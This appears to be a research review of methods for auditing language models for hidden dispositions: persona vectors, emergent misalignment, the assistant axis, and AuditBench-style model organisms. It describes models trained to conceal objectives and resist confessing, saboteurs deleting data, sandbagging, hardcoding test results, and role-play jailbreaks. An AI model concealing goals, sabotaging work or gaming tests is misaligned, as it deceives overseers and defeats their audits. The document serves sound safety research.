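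A model's activations before fine-tuning can contain information about what the fine-tuning will do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning it on narrow harmful data. These activations could predict how well aligned the model's answer to each question would be afterwards.

A trait is harder to identify from the change that fine-tuning causes in a model's activations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each trained to show a different trait. About half of the average shift in each copy's activations was common to all 24. The traits fell into six groups based on the models' behaviour, but only the empathy group appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Auditors should therefore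 compare any shift in activations after fine-tuning with the shift in a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

Steering can also damage other abilities. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering models away from unwanted traits reduced the traits from between 4% and 34% of cases to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except in a Llama model steered away from making things up, where it fell to 40%. Fine-tuning the models on examples of the traits raised the rates to between 89% and 100%. Steering during that fine-tuning kept the models coherent but only partly prevented the traits. It also changed how the models handled harmful requests, mostly for the better.

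### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training broadly changing a model's behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

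Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which divided GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one to see which changed its behaviour.

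The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm.

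Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its initial training text to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Bad medical advice is more probable from a malicious character than from a helpful assistant, so training on such advice strengthens the malicious character. That character also recommends crimes, so the model begins to recommend them too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

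The toxic persona feature might give an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the model trained on 5% bad data may have had no broad misalignment, or its misbehaviour may have been too rare to show up in a test with 44 prompts. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. This case is more encouraging because the model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

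### Does emergent misalignment replicate?

Later studies have reproduced emergent misalignment, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models trained on insecure code. Only two, both very large, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one run. The choice of data may partly explain these results, since Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found emergent misalignment in all four open models it studied, with misalignment rates between 17% and 35%.

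In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Earlier research had linked misalignment to an abrupt change inside the network, but here that change appeared only in the first round of training. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o, and it would be worth checking whether differences in length affected that result too.

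*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the judge and the threshold, as Bloom's rates do, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Emergent misalignment seems to be real, but its frequency in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its frequency in another.

### The assistant axis

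A persona vector represents one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents how far a model has moved from its usual role as an assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and answer 240 questions in each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers normally minus its average activation across the roles.

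Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. With stronger steering, some wrote mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models safer when prompted to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

Models also moved along the axis without any steering. They stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding but drifted away from it when a simulated user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis. The axis therefore measures a state that changes with the conversation.

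To test whether position on the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, asked it an unrelated question, recorded its position and then made a harmful request. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The character still mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role prompt was still present when the model received the harmful request, so it could have caused both the position and the harm.

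Changing the position directly avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection on the axis and raised any projection below it to that minimum. If the minimum is 3, the method adds 0.8 of the direction to an activation with a projection of 2.2 and leaves projections of 3 or more unchanged. In two models, this cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on the same tests, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new ones.

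### What internal evidence has to show

Before claiming that a direction is the source of a disposition, an auditor should check that it predicts the behaviour on new prompts. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing it should reduce it. Almost any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so the auditor should also check that unrelated directions of the same size have neither effect. The auditor also has to measure the right behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steered models' statements diverged from the strategies they played.

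In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran most of these checks on one Qwen model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. He then removed or added these directions, and did the same with random ones.

| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
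| Removed throughout harmful fine-tuning | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only while the fine-tuned model answers | Misalignment falls by about a third | No reduction |
| Added to the original model | Misalignment rises from 0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |

This is strong evidence that the directions can affect misalignment, but the comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. A few random directions out of 5,120 contain very little of the model's activity, so removing them disturbs the network much less than removing directions it uses heavily. Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run a control with directions the model uses as heavily as the persona directions. Removing the persona directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The model may therefore have lost the ability to imitate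 any bad adviser, which would be a much less specific effect.

The second row also shows that timing matters. The directions seem necessary for the misalignment to form in this set-up, but removing them later eliminates only about a third of it. The rest may depend on other directions, or the later removal may be less effective. The training method may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that fine-tuning with LoRA moved models towards a misaligned persona direction, while fine-tuning the whole network moved them away from it.

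### Why successful steering is not enough

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a "control handle" and requires separate evidence for the claim that the vector is one of the model's own internal variables.

In the earlier example of activations with two numbers, suppose the first number tracks how many exclamation marks the model writes, and only the second affects whether it agrees with a false claim. Sycophantic answers contain more exclamation marks, so the persona vector (3, 4) includes both. Adding either (3, 4) or (−3, 4) raises the second number by 4, so both make the model more sycophantic by the same amount. Yet the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.28, where 1 means they point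 the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The auditor therefore can't determine from successful steering which vector the model uses. In this example it uses neither, because its agreement depends only on the second number.

Something similar may happen in real models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest persona vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones but still steered the finished model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on steering doesn't address whether the direction it finds is unique.

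A vector may change behaviour only when researchers add far more of it than the model ever produces. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore includes a test that limits the added vector to the size of the shift that a real change of prompt causes. An auditor can test whether a direction contributes to ordinary behaviour by finding prompts that naturally produce sycophancy, removing the direction and checking whether the sycophancy falls while other abilities remain intact. If it falls by a third, the direction is one contributor among several.

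### Features that respond to words

Even a direction that reliably accompanies a behaviour may track only the words that usually go with that behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026) for features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts, they chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between passages of written-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

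They then found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A feature that represents reasoning should barely respond, because adding "wait" or "therefore" to a recipe doesn't turn it into an argument. The researchers measured the response as

d = (mean activity with the tokens − mean activity without them) / standard deviation

If the mean rises from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation is 3, then d = 1, which counts as a large effect (0.8 or more). Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded, including those with effects as small as d = 0.2. Counting only large effects, the share was 23% to 66% in the 14 main combinations, which is still a lot for features that are supposed to represent reasoning.

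For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro looked for other counterexamples. It wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the feature barely activated. Many features turned out to respond to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None of the 248 features tested in this way met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and the original passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for reasoning. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, so their result is evidence against labelling single features as reasoning features, but not against the idea that the network represents reasoning.

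A sparse autoencoder may favour such words because its training penalises using many features at once. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the model in which the penalty reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets any smaller component to zero. Suppose a passage of reasoning produces one component of size 3 for the word "wait", and the content of the argument is spread over nine components of size 1. The two parts have the same overall size, because √(9 × 1²) = 3. If the penalty subtracts 1 from each component, the component for "wait" shrinks to 2 and all nine components for the argument become zero.

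Trait features could have the same problem. Sycophantic answers often contain flattering phrases, so a feature that separates them from other answers may track flattery instead of agreement with the user. An auditor can test this with a prompt in which the user claims that 7 × 8 is 54.

| Answer | Feature tracks agreement with errors | Feature tracks flattering phrases |
|---|---|---|
| "What a great question! It's actually 56." | Low activity | High activity |
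| "Yes, 54." | High activity | Low activity |

The toxic persona feature should be tested in a similar way, since steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens that activate it have no obvious connection with toxicity, so it is probably not a simple word detector, but it could still track a style of writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, the features that changed most during harmful fine-tuning mainly concerned single tokens or the structure of prompts and conversations. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play also became more active in every model, so the changes weren't only superficial.

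Nadaf's method gives some protection against this confound. The model generated each answer once, then processed it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, its wording could not have caused the difference in activations, although the wording of the prompts still could have. The resulting directions overlapped with directions for writing style by about 18%, compared with about 0.2% for random directions, so they were mostly distinct from the styles he tested but not independent of them.

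Steering alone can't rule out an effect of style, because a model continues from the words it has already written. A direction that only makes it write "You're absolutely right" could then lead it to agree with a false claim. The auditor can check for this by starting every answer with the same neutral words, blocking flattering phrases, and seeing whether steering still changes how often the model agrees with the false claim.

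## Can auditors find behaviours that were planted on purpose?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or has one that the audit missed. To measure how often a method succeeds, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know. They create these models, called model organisms, by deliberately training a behaviour into a model.

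Testing auditors also requires similar models without the planted behaviour, to measure false alarms. If an auditor reports a hidden behaviour in 18 of 20 model organisms but also in 12 of 20 controls, a positive report is only weak evidence of a planted behaviour.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data.

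Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Other behaviours can be much harder to find. In a later game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, none of ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models.

Finding a model's behaviours is also easier than finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several hundred model organisms to train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They applied it to an open copy of the model from the 2025 game, which has 52 known behaviours. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never reported that it was pursuing high reward-model scores. An auditor could test each reported behaviour as a possible disposition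 and still not know the objective that connects them.

### AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

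Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had done so. They report that, when asked, the conversation-trained models acknowledged the behaviour on about 9% of prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%.

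They therefore trained the models against confessing, again in two ways. One method used only example answers without a confession, while the other, called KTO, also used confessions as examples to avoid. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession give 56 models.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

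| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three tools, without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these tools requires access to the network's activations, but with automatic prompts they did better than every tool that does.

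The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of document-trained models that had only seen example denials, and on 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models that had undergone KTO. On those harder models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of audits for the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% for the conversation-trained ones. We would expect this gap if the tool mostly makes a model repeat the kind of document it was trained on.

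These rates measure hits but not false alarms, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An agent that always named the same ten of the 14 behaviours would succeed on 71% of models without examining any of them. The real agent doesn't have the list, but a generic guess such as "it flatters the user" will sometimes be right by luck. Running the same agent on unmodified copies of Llama would show how often it reports these behaviours when nobody has planted them.

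Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate with their adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the current version of AuditBench reports a 58.0% success rate for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, an LLM judge was given a description of the planted behaviour and decided whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

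Agents often don't use a tool enough. When text completion was available without automatic prompts, the agent didn't use it at all in two thirds of the runs. The automatic version solves this by having another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts and returning all the results at once.

A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

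Finally, the agent has to think of the right explanation. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. The judge had an easier task because it only had to recognise evidence for an answer it already knew. This explains part of the gap, which a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might narrow.

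### Traces of fine-tuning

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can compare them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

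An agent with these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only query the original and fine-tuned models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many queries. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always treating cake-related words as slightly more likely. When they removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

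Other methods compare the weights themselves. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, a singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each σ gives the size of a part and the largest comes first. If the sizes were 6, 2 and 1, the first part would account for 36/41, or 88%, of the total squared change. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) isolates the first part to expose the planted behaviour. On AuditBench this worked much better than earlier methods for document-trained models, but hardly better than the baseline for conversation-trained ones.

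Weight changes are also a weak basis for deciding whether fine-tuning was harmful. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a related method separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.66 (chance is 0.5). That test covered only some of the weight matrices and was designed to answer a different question, so it doesn't contradict the AuditBench result.

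### How quickly a model learns a behaviour

Activation and weight comparisons need the original model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried an approach that doesn't. They fine-tuned a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. If the model already shows the behaviour in some situation nobody has found, it should learn to show it everywhere with less training. Their measure is

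R = score after training a share p of the parameters / score after training all of them

The researchers first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers, while the other never did. Ten attempts to make the models reveal the behaviour produced about the same results for both models in a pair. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the two models in all five pairs. When the researchers compared behaviours within a single model, the method identified the hidden one in four of the five models.

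The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both controls, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This comparison may overstate how well the method works, because ordinary safety training probably discourages outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code. A better control would be an equally mild fault that Qwen doesn't have.

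Kane and colleagues did not establish the method's hit or false-alarm rates. The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, though they don't have to match it exactly. A positive result is evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't show the conditions under which the behaviour appears, which an auditor needs to know to describe a disposition.

### Did the planting work?

Before testing their method on AuditBench, Kane and colleagues checked whether the models had the behaviours they were described as having. They examined 13 models based on Qwen3-14B, using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts that should trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

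Only seven models passed. Those that failed included the models for flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty to Russia. The flattery model may have been too similar to the original Qwen, since many assistants already flatter users.

This affects how researchers should score an auditor. Suppose an auditor finds the planted behaviour in six of the seven models that passed and in none of the others. Its hit rate is 46% over all 13 models but 86% over the seven that clearly have the behaviour. Some of the apparent misses could be correct reports that the model shows nothing unusual. Scores can also be too high, because a guess that matches a model's description counts as a hit even if the model barely shows the behaviour.

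The check doesn't invalidate the AuditBench results in the table, which come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of these models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, although this is a weaker standard. Researchers should test whether each version of a model has the planted behaviour before using that behaviour as the right answer, as they would test any other claim about a model's disposition.

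### Finding saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit and added controls. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit. Two other versions, the controls, had harmless fine-tuning. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the five models, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to examine the results.

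He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so the result is probably not luck, but it gives only a rough idea of the error rates. The 95% upper bound is 63% for the miss rate, based on three saboteurs, and 78% for the false-alarm rate, based on two benign models.

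On its own, the automated part of the audit caught only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations usually included the sabotage, but that evidence was lost in the overall report and the average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

All five models, including the two controls with harmless fine-tuning, scored worse for misalignment than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. If the researchers had used the public version as their only control, the automated scores would have seemed to detect all three saboteurs, and the researchers would not have seen that harmless fine-tuning also worsened the scores.

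### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. In support of this, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training on conversations, and their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the narrow training data when they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text. Narrow training may also help some of the AuditBench tools that work from outside the network. The AuditBench agent discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers because user sampling made the model write messages from people who said they worked there, much like the users in its training data.

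A stronger test compares models that show the same behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. In the most realistic version, they altered part of the data from a model's original preference training, so the model learned the quirk along with its other habits. They also trained further models on answers from models that already had a quirk.

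Tools that read or change activations were often worse at identifying the quirk in models trained with altered preference data than in models given the usual fine-tuning afterwards. The quirk was generally much harder still to identify in models trained on another model's answers. The researchers had matched how often the models showed each quirk, so differences in frequency can't explain these results. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the ranking of the other training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. A hit rate measured on one kind of model organism is therefore poor evidence about another kind, and is probably too optimistic for behaviours that arise in ordinary post-training.

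However, planting a behaviour can make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. In one set of model organisms, training to answer only "yes" or "no" left a model unable to explain its decisions, which made it harder to audit. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, how much general knowledge a model kept correlated at 0.76 with how easy it was to read with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that some auditing failures on model organisms come from damage that a released model would not have. AuditBench models were also trained not to confess their behaviours, whereas nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its habit of mentioning goblins.

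Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model organism's general abilities and the naturalness of its outputs, as well as its planted behaviour. They also reduce the damage by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

At q = 1 the model keeps the full effect of the fine-tuning, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but restores most of the lost abilities.

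Shenoy and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that a behaviour was present before the adapter was trained. They trained an adapter on an AuditBench model that already had a hidden behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. They tried this with two behaviours, which the model then described in 8% and 10% of answers. When they added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapter therefore still works on behaviours that were already present, but much less often.

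The best reply to the objection would be a high hit rate on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues have begun testing such behaviours, including Qwen's false claims about running code and Gemma 3's tendency to express distress in long conversations. But they could test these only because other researchers had already found them, in Qwen's case with a large automated search for prompts. A collection of such cases leaves out the behaviours that every existing method has missed, so a hit rate measured on it would also be too optimistic.
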